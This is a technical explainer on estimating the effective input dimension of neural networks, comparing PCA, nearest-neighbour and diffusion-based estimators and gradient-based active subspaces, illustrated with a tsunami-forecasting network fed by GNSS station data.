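# Estimating the effective input space of a neural network, and what its dimension means for robustness analysis

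## Raw dimension, effective dimension and the tsunami warning network

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights. It takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers and produces another list. The length of the input list is the network's raw input dimension, D, which can run into the thousands or millions. In practice, the inputs vary in far fewer ways, and usually only some of the possible changes to an input affect the output strongly. The term "effective input space" has no standard definition. It can mean the few directions along which the data vary, or the few to which the network responds. Anyone doing robustness analysis, the study of how far a small change to the input can move the output, has to distinguish between these senses.

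In 2022, Donsub Rim and co-workers built a neural network that forecasts tsunamis from ground motion. Rim, Suri and colleagues later examined its sensitivity to small input changes in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2024). Its input comes from 60 stations, each measuring three components of motion with 512 time samples per component, so D = 60 × 3 × 512 = 92,160. How many of those numbers can vary independently?

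The software accepts any value in any of the 92,160 input coordinates, so all of them can vary independently. In an earthquake, very few can, because one rupture moves all the stations, neighbouring stations move alike, and a station's position changes little from one second to the next. Training covers only the combinations that earthquakes produce, but a faulty sensor or ordinary measurement noise can produce others. Random noise also spreads over all the coordinates, so little of it falls along any few given directions, whereas someone searching for the worst possible change can put all of it into one. Predicting what a perturbation can do therefore requires knowing how many directions the network responds to, which ones they are, and whether the training data ever varied along them.

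### The terms in three dimensions

A toy network with D = 3 shows the differences. It has inputs x, y and z and one output. Every training input lies on a circle of radius 1 in the horizontal plane, so x = cos t, y = sin t and z = 0. After training, the network computes xy + 10z.

The data subspace is the set of linear directions along which the training inputs vary. Here it has two dimensions, x and y. The intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally. Here it is one, because the angle t fixes a point on the circle. Both figures are right, because a linear method measures the dimension of the plane that contains the circle, while a local method measures the dimension of the circle itself.

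The Jacobian of a network at a given input is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying it by a small input step gives the approximate change in the output. The toy network has one output and three inputs, so its Jacobian is the single row (y, x, 10). The singular value decomposition (SVD) factorises the Jacobian into orthogonal input directions, orthogonal output directions, and a stretching factor for each pair, called a singular value. A step of length ε along an input direction with singular value s moves the output by about sε. The sensitivity subspace is spanned by the input directions along which a small change alters the output most. At a single input, these are the directions with the largest singular values.

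A one-row matrix has at most one nonzero singular value, so at any single input the toy network responds to exactly one direction. That direction changes with the input. It is proportional to (0, 1, 10) at (1, 0, 0) and to (1, 0, 10) at (0, 1, 0).

Averaging over the circle gives a different result. The usual method multiplies the Jacobian's transpose by the Jacobian at each input and takes the mean. For the toy network, the mean is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/2, 1/2 and 100. On average, the network responds far more strongly to z than to x or y, but it responds to all three directions, although it responds to only one at each input.

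The data vary in x and y, the network responds on average mostly to z, and at a given input it responds to changes along one tilted line. None of these facts follows from the others. Because z is zero in every training input, any other coefficient on z would fit the training data as well as 10 does.

The relative size of a perturbation is its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by that of the input. Halfway round the first quarter of the circle, x and y are both about 0.71 and the output is 0.5. The input there has norm 1, so a perturbation of length 0.01 has relative size 1%.

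- A step in the direction of the circle leaves the output at 0.5 to four decimal places or so.
- A step outward, within the horizontal plane, raises it to about 0.51, a change of 2%.
- A step straight up raises it to 0.6, a change of 20%.

The outward and upward steps are both off-manifold perturbations, which move an input away from the surface on which the data lie (here a curve). Only the upward step also leaves the data subspace. An adversarial example is an input that a search has changed slightly so that the output changes a great deal. On the toy network, the search would find a perturbation that points almost straight up. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the error and pulls the input back whenever the perturbation exceeds a fixed size.

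Many networks are simpler than the toy function in that their only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, omit the constant terms and write such a network as a product of weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between each pair to record which units are active. As long as the same units stay active, the full network is an affine map, meaning a fixed matrix plus a constant, and the Jacobian is that matrix. When one unit switches on or off, the matrix changes by a term of rank one. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) The response at one input is therefore exact in some neighbourhood of that input but may be wrong farther away.

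Rim and colleagues use another rewriting, the low-rank Householder expansion (LRHE), which expresses a ReLU network at one input as a fixed linear map plus an input-dependent map whose rank is below the number of layers. The LRHE is therefore another way to compute where the network responds at one input, this time from the weights.

### A different quantity with the same name

"Intrinsic dimension" also has a second meaning in machine learning, which concerns a network's weights and not directly its inputs. Liu and Li (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, described a way to measure how many adjustable numbers a network needs to learn a task. They picked a random starting point in the space of all weights, drew a random subspace through it, and let training move only within that subspace. They then enlarged the subspace until training began to succeed. A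 network with about 200,000 weights needed about 750 dimensions to learn to classify the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the two numbers happen to be close and are easy to confuse. One of Liu and Li's experiments shows that they measure different things. They shuffled the pixels, using the same permutation for every image, and the figure for a convolutional network rose from 290 to 1,400. This shuffle only relabels the input axes, so the distances between images stay the same, and so must the intrinsic dimension of the data. Random labels had an even larger effect. A network that had to memorise 5,000 of them needed 90,000 dimensions, though the images were still ordinary digits. From here on, intrinsic dimension means the number of coordinates that describe the data.

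### The tsunami network

The network forecasts tsunami waves around Puget Sound, in Washington State, after an earthquake on the Cascadia Subduction Zone, a large fault off the Pacific coast of North America. *Mining Causality from Continuous-time Dynamics Models* (2022) explains that a tsunami from that fault can reach the Sound's populated shores only through the Strait of Juan de Fuca. Forecasters often rely on direct measurements of the wave. LeVeque, Rim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tsunami Early Warning from GNSS Data using Convolutional Neural Networks* that such measurements exist at few places and arrive only once the tsunami has passed the sensor. Ground-motion data are available much sooner. Stations on land track their own position with a Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS), such as GPS, and their displacement during the earthquake carries information about how the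 sea floor moved.

Each of the 60 stations supplies its eastward, northward and vertical displacement once a second for 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes. The output is the height of the water surface at three gauges, with 256 samples for each, or 3 × 256 = 768 numbers. Gauge 702 is near the entrance to the strait, gauge 901 is in Discovery Bay and gauge 911 is further in. The forecast covers six hours, according to a poster by Rim and colleagues.

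Very large earthquakes are too rare to provide enough records for training a network, so the data are synthetic. They start from 1,300 simulated Cascadia earthquakes with magnitudes from 7.8 to 9.3. As LeVeque and colleagues describe, a program called MudPy generates each earthquake with a Karhunen–Loève expansion, which builds a random pattern by adding up fixed patterns with random weights. MudPy then computes the signals at the GNSS stations and the motion of the sea floor, and a second program, GeoClaw, simulates the resulting tsunami.

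Rim and colleagues give 1,300 as the number of earthquakes used for training data, but the network was trained on fewer in the main 2022 experiments. The designers kept the 959 events that caused significant tsunamis, trained on 613 of them, and held back the rest for validation and testing. They reported similar results with the full, unfiltered set.

The network has a standard convolutional architecture. A convolution slides a short filter along the time axis and combines the signals at each position into a new set of series, called channels. A max-pooling layer then keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length of each series. The network applies nine such pairs of layers, then eight transpose convolutions, which lengthen the series again. A leaky ReLU with slope 1/2 between the pairs leaves positive values unchanged and halves negative ones. Unlike an ordinary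 ReLU, it destroys no information, because doubling the negative values reverses it. Any information loss therefore occurs in the convolutions and the pooling. The designers trained an ensemble of 25 such networks, and the 2024 analysis concerns one of them.

In that analysis, Rim and colleagues call the network unstable at an input if a perturbation of relative size 0.5% changes the forecast by more than 10%. They chose 0.5% because it is well within the noise of real GNSS measurements, and because physically a slightly different ground motion should produce a slightly different wave. Johnson and Rim restated the case in 2026 with a threshold of a 30% change in the output, so "adversarial example" has two definitions for this network.

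Perturbations whose norm is 0.5% of the input's are not all equally hard to notice. If the perturbation is spread evenly, it changes each of the 92,160 numbers by 0.5% of the typical (root-mean-square) input value, or five millimetres if the typical displacement is one metre. If it is concentrated in a single number, it changes that number by about 1.5 times the typical value (0.005 × √92,160), or a metre and a half, which an operator would notice.

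### What the sizes alone imply

Arithmetic on these figures already sets some limits on the number of directions, without any measurement of the data or the trained weights.

Subtracting the average event from each of the 1,300 events leaves remainders that sum to zero, so any one of them follows from the other 1,299, and together they span at most 1,299 directions. The training data therefore does not vary along at least 92,160 − 1,299 = 90,861 directions. For a network fitted to 613 events, the limit falls to 612, which leaves at least 91,548. Both limits come only from the sample size. Any 1,300 lists of random numbers would also have a limit of 1,299, and a 1,301st earthquake could well fall outside the span. The true dimension of the data may be far lower, since the simulator mixes a stock of fixed patterns, but finding it takes statistical estimation.

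The Jacobian of the response has 768 rows, one for each output number, so its rank is at most 768. At any one input, small steps in at least 92,160 − 768 = 91,392 independent directions therefore leave the forecast unchanged.

The middle of the network may give an even lower limit. If the convolutions preserve length, nine halvings reduce 512 samples to one, and eight doublings expand that one to 256, which matches the output. At the narrowest point, each channel therefore holds one number, so the layer holds as many numbers as it has channels. Everything in the forecast that depends on the input passes through these numbers. The channel counts appear to be powers of two, rising from 2⁶ = 64 at the first convolution to 2⁹ = 512 at the ninth. If so, the Jacobian has rank at most 512. This limit is inferred from the pattern of the layers, so 768 is the limit to rely on until someone checks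 the channel counts against the code.

Both limits apply to one input at a time. The pooling layers select different samples for different earthquakes, and different units cross zero, so the 512 or 768 directions can change from one input to the next, as the toy network's single direction did along the circle. Over many inputs they could add up to far more, but the first convolution limits the total. It is a fixed linear map, so any direction it cancels is lost for every input. It has 32,768 outputs (64 channels of 512 samples), so at least 59,392 input directions can never affect the forecast. The 32,768 limit is loose, and 64 inputs with entirely separate sets of 512 directions would be enough to reach it. An average over the training set can therefore give a much larger sensitivity subspace than any single input does.

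Limits like these are a poor guide to how vulnerable the network is, because rank counts the nonzero singular values regardless of size. A Jacobian whose only nonzero singular value is 1,000 has rank one, yet a tiny input change in the right direction would drastically alter the forecast. If all 768 singular values were 0.01, the rank would be the highest possible here, but the forecast would barely change whichever direction the input moved. A worst-case search needs only one sensitive direction, and on this network PGD found one in which a 0.5% change in the input changed the forecast by 36%.

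The dimension counts also do not determine how much the data subspace overlaps with the sensitivity subspace at one input. Together the two take up at most 1,299 + 768 = 2,067 of the 92,160 input dimensions, so they could be entirely separate. They could also overlap completely, with every sensitive direction inside the span of the data. If a sensitive direction pointed at random, about 1.4% of its squared length would fall inside that span (1,299 divided by 92,160). Training does not place directions at random, so the real overlap has to be measured. The overlap matters particularly for this network because its designers trained it on simulated signals with no noise added, while the record from a real station contains noise that can have components along any of the 90,861 directions in which the training data did not vary.

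## Estimating the dimension of the data from training examples

The limit of 1,299 directions depends only on the number of events, so a better estimate has to use the recorded values. Principal component analysis (PCA) estimates the data subspace. Methods that compare each example with its nearest neighbours estimate the intrinsic dimension, d.

### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a matrix with one training input per row, so the tsunami data give 1,300 rows and 92,160 columns. Subtracting each column's average centres the data. The SVD of the centred matrix then gives orthogonal directions in input space, each with a singular value s. The variance of the data along a direction is λ = s²/(n − 1), where n is the number of examples. These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix. They can be computed without building that matrix, which would have about 8.5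 billion entries here. The 1,300 × 1,300 matrix of inner products between the centred events has the same nonzero eigenvalues, multiplied by n − 1.

Noise and rounding leave almost every eigenvalue slightly above zero, so the analyst needs a rule for where to stop counting. The explained-variance rule keeps the smallest number of directions whose eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total, often 95%. The participation ratio needs no threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares:

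PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly k. Unequal eigenvalues give a lower value.

Suppose that seven directions have variances 60, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5, totaling 100. The first five add up to 90 and the first six to 95, so the 95% rule keeps six directions. The squares add up to 3,900, so the participation ratio is 10,000/3,900, or about 2.6. It is this low because squaring gives the largest variance much more weight. The low ratio can mislead a robustness analysis, since the training data varied along all seven directions and the network had a chance to learn how to respond to each.

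Weak noise makes both rules overestimate the signal's dimension when the raw dimension is large. If we add independent noise of variance 0.01 to each of 92,160 coordinates in the same seven-direction example, the noise variance along any one direction is only 1/6,000 of the strongest signal's. But the total noise variance is 921.6, nine times the signal's. The 95% rule then needs about 87,000 directions, and the participation ratio rises to about 267. (These figures use the true variances. PCA on 1,300 noisy events would return at most 1,299 directions.) This problem affects real recordings but not the tsunami training data, which contain no added noise.

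PCA can also give a much higher figure than d even when the data is clean. For example, if a one-second pulse can arrive at any moment in a 512-second record, the arrival time alone describes each record, so d is 1. But pulses that arrive in different seconds do not overlap, so PCA finds about 511 equally important directions. In the tsunami data, the time when seismic waves reach a station varies with where the rupture starts and how fast it spreads, so the PCA count is probably much higher than the intrinsic dimension.

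### Estimators that use near neighbours

Local PCA relies on the fact that a small enough piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat. It runs PCA on each example together with its K nearest neighbours, counts the important directions, and averages the counts over all examples. The usual rule, which Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971, counts the eigenvalues that exceed 5% of the largest one (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). The version that *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) uses as a baseline instead counts the leading directions needed to reach a fixed share of the local variance. With either rule, the count at one example cannot exceed K, because K + 1 points vary in at most K directions around their mean.

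The maximum likelihood estimator, which Levina and Bickel published in 2004, works with distances. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the dth power of its radius, so doubling the radius should multiply the number of neighbours inside it by 2 to the power d. To turn this into an estimate, assume that the examples near a given point fall at random with constant density. The expected number within distance t is then C·t^d, for some unknown constant C. If K neighbours lie at distances T₁ to T_K inside a ball of radius R, the log-likelihood is the sum of log(C·d·T^(d−1)) over the neighbours, minus C·R^d. Setting its derivative with respect to C to zero gives C·R^d = K. Doing the same for d, and substituting, gives

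d = K / [log(R/T₁) + … + log(R/T_K)]

The estimate is therefore the inverse of the average logarithm of R/T. In practice R is usually the distance to the farthest neighbour in the group, and the average is taken over the nearer ones. If the fourth neighbour is at distance 1 and the nearer three are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the estimate is 1.3. If the nearer three are at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, it is 7.9. Neighbours at similar distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

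*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) reduces the neighbourhood to two points. Its estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances from an example to its first and second nearest neighbours.

1. Assume again that nearby examples fall at random with constant density ρ, so that a region of volume v is empty with probability e^(−ρv). The ball that reaches the first neighbour has volume v₁ = ω·r₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The shell between the two neighbours has volume v₂ = ω·(r₂^d − r₁^d). Both volumes are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.
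2. The probability that v₂ is more than x times v₁ is the integral of ρe^(−ρv) · e^(−ρxv) over all v from zero upward, which equals 1/(1 + x). The density has dropped out.
3. Dividing the volumes gives v₂/v₁ = μ^d − 1. Substituting x = m^d − 1 shows that μ exceeds a value m with probability m^(−d).
4. Taking logarithms, −log P(μ > m) = d · log m. A plot of the left side against log m is a straight line through the origin, and its slope is d.

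The method computes μ for every example, sorts the values, and uses the share of examples above each value in place of the probability. Facco and colleagues fit the line to the lowest 90% of the values, because a few very large ones can distort the fit. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the estimated dimension was 6.05 using all the values and 22.16 using the lowest 90%. For a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, both estimates were 2.01.

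TwoNN doesn't require choosing a neighbourhood size, and it assumes constant density only as far as each point's second nearest neighbour. However, the median ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.035 in 20, so small errors in the distances can change the estimate considerably. TwoNN and maximum likelihood also estimate only the dimension of the data surface. Local PCA supplies its directions as well, which are needed to determine whether a particular perturbation would push an input off the surface.

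### Why the estimates disagree

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, ran all three neighbourhood methods on standard image collections, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Raw dimension | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all digits | 784 | 38 | 13.36 | 14.90 |
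| MNIST, digit 1 only | 784 | 8 | 9.65 | 12.98 |
| MNIST, digit 8 only | 784 | 32 | 15.65 | 16.60 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 3,072 | 9 | 27.66 | 31.65 |

All the estimates are far below the raw dimension but agree on little else. Local PCA estimates the dimension of the digits at four times that of the photographs, while the other two methods estimate it at half that of the photographs.

The cut-off in local PCA probably explains much of this reversal. Local PCA discards directions in which the data vary much less than in the strongest ones, while estimators based on distance ratios have no such cut-off. Photographs differ from each other mainly in broad patterns of light and colour, so finer variation would fall below the cut-off.

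A local PCA estimate means little without its settings, because it depends on the number of neighbours and the cut-off. TwoNN has no settings to tune. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also analysed the digit 1, using 6,742 images, and their TwoNN estimate of 12.98 matched that of Haldar and colleagues to two decimal places. Their local PCA estimate, however, was 15.41, while Haldar and colleagues got 8.

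Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere and estimated its dimension using different numbers of neighbours. As the neighbourhood grew, the local PCA estimate rose, because a larger piece of the sphere bends into an extra direction, while the maximum likelihood estimate fell. Both levelled off between about 20 and 50 neighbours. The survey recommends trying a wide range of neighbourhood sizes and looking for a range over which the estimate is stable.

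When data is noisy, adding more of it can make the dimension estimate worse. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added very weak noise in 20 directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2, but larger ones gave higher estimates. Adding points brings neighbours closer together, and once the distances between them are as small as the noise, the estimate starts to include the noise directions. Facco and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation on subsamples of different sizes and taking the value at which the estimate levels off. For 1,032 handwritten 2s, the estimate was level at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, and it was higher for the whole set. Haldar and colleagues' TwoNN estimate for the 2s is also higher, at 15.29, as one would expect if they used more images. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based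 Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, extended the method to ratios between more distant neighbours, such as the second and the fourth. This makes it less sensitive to noise and shows how the dimension changes with scale without discarding data.

In the survey's tests, how sharply a sphere curves did not affect the dimension estimates, since a smaller sphere is only a scaled copy of a larger one, but uneven curvature did. With 500 points on a three-dimensional surface that winds through six dimensions, local PCA gave an estimate of 5.83, almost the dimension of the surrounding space, while maximum likelihood gave 3.36. Choosing a neighbourhood size is difficult when data are both curved and noisy, because a small neighbourhood may contain mostly noise and a large one may be far from flat.

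When the dimension is high, estimates from a small sample can be too low. With 500 points on a five-dimensional sphere, maximum likelihood gave 4.78 and TwoNN gave 4.90, but on a 20-dimensional sphere they gave only 13.54 and 15.90. The estimates fall short because neighbours are farther apart in higher dimensions. If 1,300 points fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, the point nearest the centre is typically at distance 0.02 in two dimensions, 0.22 in five and 0.69 in 20. Halving that distance in 20 dimensions would take about a million times as many points.

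Local PCA did far better on the 20-dimensional sphere, with an estimate of 19.76, but it did not do as well on real data. For 698 images of a sculpted face that vary only in two camera angles and the lighting, local PCA gave 10.05, maximum likelihood 4.34 and TwoNN 3.49. For recordings of spoken letters, where earlier work puts the dimension between 16 and 22, local PCA gave 34.44 and TwoNN 9.11. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux attribute local PCA's overestimates to the many small but nonzero eigenvalues that add up when the raw dimension is high. They recommend TwoNN and CA-PCA, a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature, as default choices. That advice relies heavily on results from synthetic surfaces, though, since CA-PCA gave 25.71 for the face images and 84.66 for the digit 1.

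### Can the bias be corrected?

Researchers have long known that the maximum likelihood and TwoNN estimators underestimate the dimension when it is high. They often treat the result as a lower bound and trust only comparisons between estimates, assuming that every estimate is low by a similar amount. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that even these comparisons can be wrong.

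Their argument uses Lipschitz maps, which are functions that never increase a distance by more than some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten or merge parts of a surface but cannot raise its dimension. Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and most other standard layers are Lipschitz, so the true dimension of the data can only stay the same or fall as they pass through a network. Published estimates nevertheless rise in the early layers of many networks. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise when they analysed image classes separately, and again in three language models, using the estimator of Denti and colleagues. Since the true dimension cannot have risen, the estimation error must have changed from layer to layer.

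The result concerns activations inside networks, but analysts apply the same estimators to inputs, so it also matters for preparing station data. Multiplying all vertical displacements by ten doesn't change the true dimension of the data, since dividing by ten undoes it. But it changes which events are nearest neighbours, and so it can change the estimate. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation can have the same effect, so estimates made with different scaling are not comparable.

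A diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data, can also be used to estimate the dimension. One can compute the score from the model, which is the direction in which the probability density rises fastest. Close to the surface on which the data lie, the score points back towards the surface. Noise can push a point off a d-dimensional surface in D − d directions, so an SVD of scores computed at many points near one example should show about D − d large singular values. The remaining directions lie along the surface. Another method estimates d from how the model's density estimate changes as the noise grows.

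Diffusion models give much higher estimates. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, against 12.98 and 14.03 from TwoNN in Haldar and colleagues' tests. It also states that maximum likelihood severely underestimates the dimension of images. This known bias supports the higher figures, but no one has a true value for handwritten digits to check them against, and diffusion models introduce other errors. If the model has not learned to correct small deviations in some direction off the surface, the method will count that direction as part of the surface and overestimate the dimension. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) points out that the noise level sets the scale of the estimate, as the neighbourhood size does for the older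 methods, and that the statistical theory is still developing.

These methods also take a lot of computation, because they need either many runs of the model or its gradients. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs less. When a model is trained to predict the noise in an example, it can recover the part that points off the surface, because clean data would never lie there. It cannot recover the part along the surface, because that noise turns one plausible example into another. Each of the d directions along the surface therefore leaves an error that training cannot remove, and the ordinary training loss, suitably scaled, cannot fall below d. In the paper's tests, this loss was a competitive estimator of d and used less memory. A diffusion model trained on 1,300 tsunami records would have a harder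 task than any of these, because image collections typically contain tens of thousands of examples.

### Counting the freedom in an earthquake record

We can tell from the physics of the recordings, without running an estimator, that the tsunami network's data has limited dimension. One reason is that ground displacement changes smoothly over time, so most of the 512 samples in a series are nearly predictable from the others.

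By the time-bandwidth rule, a signal of duration T with no frequencies above B has about 2BT degrees of freedom. It is a sum of sine and cosine waves at frequencies 1/T, 2/T, 3/T and so on up to B. There are about BT of these frequencies, each with one sine and one cosine amplitude. Sampling once a second can capture frequencies up to 0.5 Hz, so a 512-second signal that uses the whole range has 2 × 0.5 × 512 = 512 degrees of freedom and no redundancy. If the fastest motion takes 20 seconds per cycle, B is 0.05 Hz and the count drops to about 51. Across 60 stations with three components each, that is roughly 9,200 numbers instead of 92,160.

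The 20-second figure is only an illustration, and the rule is approximate because a signal of finite length can't be perfectly band-limited. Earthquakes also often leave the ground permanently displaced, and the jump between the start and end of such a record spreads over all frequencies. Subtracting a smooth ramp first, and counting its height as one more number, removes most of this effect.

The stations are also redundant with each other, because they all record the same rupture. To a good approximation the earth responds linearly, so twice the slip on the fault produces twice the displacement. If we divide the fault into patches and fix when each patch slips, each of the 92,160 values is a weighted sum of the slips on the patches. The weights depend on the rock between the fault and the station, and Rim and colleagues note that the synthetic data come from a layered earth model, with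 one fixed set of rock properties at each depth. Adding a 61st station would add 1,536 input values but no new way for the earthquake to vary.

The simulator's design can lower the limit much further. The Karhunen–Loève expansion that generates the earthquakes is in effect PCA run backwards. PCA starts from examples and extracts patterns and their variances. The expansion starts from an assumed covariance between the slips on different patches, computes its eigenvectors, and adds them up with random weights:

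slip = average pattern + z₁√κ₁·φ₁ + … + z_M√κ_M·φ_M

Here φ₁ to φ_M are the patterns (slip modes), κ₁ to κ_M are their variances, and z₁ to z_M are independent random numbers. The later modes describe fine detail with little variance, so a generator can use only the first M modes.

Each earthquake then depends on M weights and q other random choices, such as its magnitude, the point where the rupture starts and the speed at which it spreads. The rest of the simulation is a fixed calculation. If that calculation is a Lipschitz map, the result that Schulte and Rügamer use for networks applies here too, and the intrinsic dimension of the records is at most M + q. With 100 modes and ten other choices, it would be at most 110, regardless of the number of stations or samples. M is a setting in the software, so anyone with the configuration can work out this bound without any statistics, as long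 as they also count the other random choices. For example, if the generator drew a separate rupture delay for every patch, each delay would count towards q.

The true dimension may be well below the cap, because the effects of slip patterns that alternate over short distances far offshore largely cancel out before they reach stations on land. The cap does not limit the dimension of the data subspace. Shifts in arrival time bend the data surface, as with the pulse earlier, so PCA on the 1,300 events could still find hundreds of directions even if d were 20.

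With a simulator, unlike with photographs, one can also generate three sets of 1,300 events, with five, 20 and 50 modes, and run each estimator on all of them. This would show at which dimension the estimates start to be too low for records of this kind, which is better evidence than any result on spheres. Any estimate above M + q for noise-free records would be wrong.

### From 1,300 simulated events to real recordings

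The 1,300 events can be used to test how well a data subspace covers further events from the same simulator. PCA on the 613 training events gives a subspace, and projecting each of the 346 held-back events onto it measures how much of the event falls outside. If the remainder is small, a new simulated earthquake rarely adds a new direction. This check is more useful than the share of variance explained in the training events, because PCA can always reproduce 613 events perfectly with 612 directions.

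Rare motions can still be missing from the sample. If none of 1,300 independent events contains a certain kind of motion, that motion could occur in up to about 0.23% of the simulator's events (3/1,300, the usual 95% limit), or one in 430. A warning might matter most for a rare type of rupture.

None of this necessarily applies to real recordings. A low estimate of d for the training data may mostly reflect the chosen value of M. Real faults are not limited to M slip patterns, and real rock varies sideways as well as with depth. Real receivers also add noise to all 92,160 values. Once the noise is comparable to the difference between neighbouring events, TwoNN and similar estimators will mostly count noise directions, and adding recordings will only raise the estimate.

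The time-bandwidth and single-rupture arguments are more reliable, since they depend on how the ground moves and not on a generator's settings. But they constrain only the ground motion, and the network's input also includes instrument errors. Suppose one receiver malfunctions halfway through an earthquake and reports a false shift of one metre in one component for the remaining 256 seconds. The input moves by 16 metres in Euclidean norm (√256), and no choice of slip modes would produce that shift at one station without moving its neighbours. The record would be far from every simulated event whether the true d was 15 or 150.

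## Finding the directions a trained network responds to

The faulty receiver puts the record far from every training event. The network's derivatives, not that distance, determine how far the forecast moves, at least for small changes. PCA and the neighbour methods do not use derivatives, so they return the same directions for any network trained on the same events.

### The gradient matrix

The matrix that averaged the toy network's response over the circle can be computed for any network. With J as the Jacobian at each training input, it is

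C = average of JᵀJ

C has one row and one column for each number in the input. For a unit vector v, vᵀCv is the average over inputs of |Jv|², the squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along v. The leading eigenvector of C is the direction in which this average is largest. Each later eigenvector maximizes the same average among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each eigenvalue λ is the average along its eigenvector, so a small step of length ε in that direction changes the output by about ε√λ (root-mean-square over the inputs).

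Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, developed the theory for functions with one output. They call the span of the leading eigenvectors of C the active subspace, a name they took from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. It is a sensitivity subspace averaged over inputs. One of their examples, the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), changes only along the direction (0.7, 0.3) and is flat along the perpendicular. C therefore has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the gradient at any point gives the corresponding direction. Varying one input at a time would correctly show that x₁ matters more than x₂, but not that the function depends on a single linear combination of the two.

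*Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (Zahm, Constantine and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to several outputs by averaging JᵀRJ, where the matrix R sets the weight of each output. For the tsunami network, equal weights would favour whichever gauge tends to have the largest waves. Someone responsible for Discovery Bay could give gauge 901 more weight and might get a different sensitivity subspace from the same network.

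The units of the inputs matter too. Recording vertical displacement in units one-tenth the size makes its values ten times larger and the corresponding derivatives ten times smaller. The best units are those in which perturbations of equal length are about equally plausible.

*Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) describes a variant that Lee proposed in 2019, which adds to C the product of the average gradient with itself. This gives extra weight to directions in which the output always changes the same way. A direction that raises the output at half the inputs and lowers it at the other half gets no extra weight, although a perturbation along it does just as much harm. Plain C therefore seems better for robustness analysis.

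### Algorithm, cost and sample size

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Draw M inputs from the training set.
2. Compute the Jacobian at each.
3. Stack the Jacobians into one tall matrix, divide by √M and take the SVD. The input directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the squared singular values are its eigenvalues.
4. Keep the leading directions, stopping at a large drop in the eigenvalues or at a chosen share of their sum.

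For the tsunami network, the stack is too large for step 3. With 613 training events and 768 outputs, it has 470,784 rows and about 43 billion entries.

Automatic differentiation software can compute products with J without building J itself. The Jacobian-vector product Jv is the output change for an input step v. The product Jᵀu is the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Either product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for one forecast. Building a full Jacobian takes 768 backward passes or 92,160 Jacobian-vector products, so backward passes are the better choice. Building one for each of the 613 events takes 470,784 backward passes.

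Finding only the leading directions takes less computation. We can start with 20 random directions and multiply each by C, which means computing Jv and then Jᵀ(Jv) at every event and averaging the results. We then make the 20 new directions perpendicular to each other and repeat. Each round stretches the components along the leading eigenvectors the most, so the directions gradually turn towards them. Five rounds take 613 × 20 × 5 = 61,300 products with J and as many with Jᵀ, or 122,600 in all, about a quarter of the computation needed for the full Jacobians. Five rounds may not be enough if the eigenvalues are close together.

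*Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a method that saves memory when each input supplies one gradient. The method stores only r columns, which it first fills with r gradients. It then computes an SVD and subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values. This sets the last column to zero, and the next gradient takes its place. With r = 50, the method would store 4.6 million numbers for the tsunami network.

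Constantine and colleagues left open how many inputs are enough to estimate C. For a function with one output, each gradient adds at most one direction to the estimate, so estimating a C of full rank takes at least as many gradients as the input has numbers. They suspected that far fewer would be enough when C has low rank.

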